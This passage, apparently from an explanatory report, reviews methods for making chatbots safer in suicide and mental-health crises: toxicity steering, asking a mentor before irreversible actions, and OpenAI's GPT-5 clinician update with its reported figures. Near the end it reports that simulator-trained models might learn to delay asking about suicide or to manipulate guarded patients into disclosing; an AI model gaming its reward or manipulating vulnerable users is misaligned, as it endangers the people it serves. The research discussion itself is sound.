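Steering had a large effect on prompts that were already toxic. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 83.2% of these prompts without steering and for 18.5% with it. Stricter settings made a larger version of GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text, so this form of caution reduces fluency.

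*Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several kinds of unwanted text at once. Developers can add or remove a kind while the system is running. Developers of a crisis chatbot might in principle include false reassurance and encouragement to keep a plan secret, but the researchers tested only sentiment and toxicity.

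### If the unit were a conversation

Steering a conversation in the same way would be much harder.

| | Finished text | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Choosing the next token | Choosing a whole reply |
| What follows | The text grows by one token | The user answers, stays silent or leaves |
| Bad outcome | Toxic text | Serious harm, often after the conversation |
| Who can judge it | A classifier that reads the text | Someone who knows what happened to the user |
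| Practice | Ten continuations of every opening | One real continuation for each user |

The third row matters most. A classifier can detect from its text whether a finished comment is toxic, but even a perfect reader couldn't tell from Dana's conversation whether she survived the night.

Training on whole conversations could also discourage omissions, which an output filter can't detect. Experts could count a conversation as bad if the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot never asked whether they meant to act on them. Training would then make the chatbot less likely to say a friendly good night, because doing so often leaves that question unasked.

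### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, which is unacceptable when an error may be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A system that has tried neither can't tell which is which, and if it tries the wrong one, its rewards will stay low permanently.

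Their solution is a mentor, a person who can show the system what they would do. At each step, the system follows this procedure:

1. It works out which action it would normally take.
2. It searches its memory for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If it finds one that is similar enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.

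The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the system's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. It can therefore become nearly self-sufficient without trying every dangerous action. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the system needs a way to decide when to ask, as well as permission to ask.

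For a chatbot, the mentor might be a crisis counsellor who writes the next reply or approves a draft. The chatbot would refer unfamiliar kinds of disclosure to the counsellor and gradually learn to handle them. This would use the counsellor's time better than referring every message that mentions death.

The proof is still a long way from such a system. After T steps, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall compared with the mentor grows in proportion to

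T^((2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving aside constants, the limit on the average shortfall falls to about 3% of its starting value after a million steps if one dimension is enough. With 10 dimensions it falls only to 53%, and with 100 to 93%. Describing a conversation would probably take many dimensions, so the guarantee might say almost nothing about the first million replies. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could improve this considerably.

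The system must also measure similarity perfectly and observe the whole state. Dana's goodbye looks much like thousands of harmless ones, so a system that compared only the wording might decide that it didn't need help. Dana could also be hiding the fact that would make her situation unfamiliar to the system. Even if the system does ask for help, a counsellor who takes 20 minutes to answer will be too late for someone who is leaving now.

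Plaut and colleagues propose studying how a system could learn caution from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as a person may become more careful about food after recovering from food poisoning. Recoverable moments could provide such experiences for chatbots. If a chatbot overlooked Dana's early remark about not waking up, and her later disclosure of suicidal thoughts revealed the mistake, it could become more alert to such remarks without anyone having died. Nobody has yet shown that lessons from recoverable moments carry over to unrecoverable ones.

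### OpenAI's training with clinicians

OpenAI has already used some training of this kind in ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives separate results for each subject:

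| Subject | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% |

In conversations about suicide, the share of replies that failed fell from 23% to 9%. External experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o.

These are good results, but they depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, notes that the company used high-risk test prompts as well as real-world data, so the 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails ordinary users. It also doesn't show whether the remaining failures were small omissions or replies that could have led to someone's death.

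Later OpenAI models have had mixed results in other researchers' tests. GPT-5.5 fully recognised every planning-stage crisis in the companion-app study, but it rarely responded as support workers wanted when the signs came one at a time. In the study of refused referrals, newer versions gave up on the referral sooner than older ones. None of these tests repeated OpenAI's measurements, so they can't show whether the 91% has improved.

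OpenAI has also used safety summaries and routed sensitive conversations to other models, rather than relying only on retraining, to change how ChatGPT behaves in particular states. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a plan to route these conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that extra care in dangerous states need not make ordinary chats worse. OpenAI still describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

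### What the training data leave out

Every form of training needs a score, and the available scores mostly measure replies. In the psychiatric study, a language model graded the interviews. Zhong and colleagues combined fixed rules with a language model's judgement, and OpenAI compared replies with its own standards. None of these scores measures whether a real person was safe the next day.

Simulated patients can hide this gap because the simulation always includes the truth about the patient. The psychiatric study is a rare check on how well such patients substitute for people. With the same automated grader, the trained model's advantage was 0.34 when a language model played the patient and 0.21 when a psychiatrist did. Across the 60 cases, the gains in simulation were almost uncorrelated with the gains that psychiatrists measured (correlation 0.09). The simulation correctly showed that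 training helped, but it poorly predicted which patients the training would help.

Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that the psychiatrists, who were also acting, may have presented symptoms too neatly. People in crisis may contradict themselves, stop mid-sentence or leave without explanation.

A model trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's mistaken assumptions. In one illustration from the psychiatric study, the model asks about a sensitive subject too early, the patient denies any problem, and the model misses the crisis. In another, it builds rapport first and learns the truth. The reward also doesn't penalize length until the interview reaches 30 turns. A model trained this way might learn to delay asking about suicide, while crisis lines ask within minutes. If real users would have answered honestly at the start, or leave before the model has built rapport, the training will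 have made the model worse at responding when there is the least time to help.

Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to open up might learn to manipulate them. Manipulation may produce a disclosure in the simulator, but a real person who felt manipulated might never confide in a chatbot again.

Training on real conversations would avoid some of these problems, but the outcomes that are easiest to record can be misleading. If a company rewarded its model whenever a user sounded grateful, Dana's thanks in her seventh message would count in favour of the model's previous reply, even though the model didn't ask in that reply whether she meant to act.
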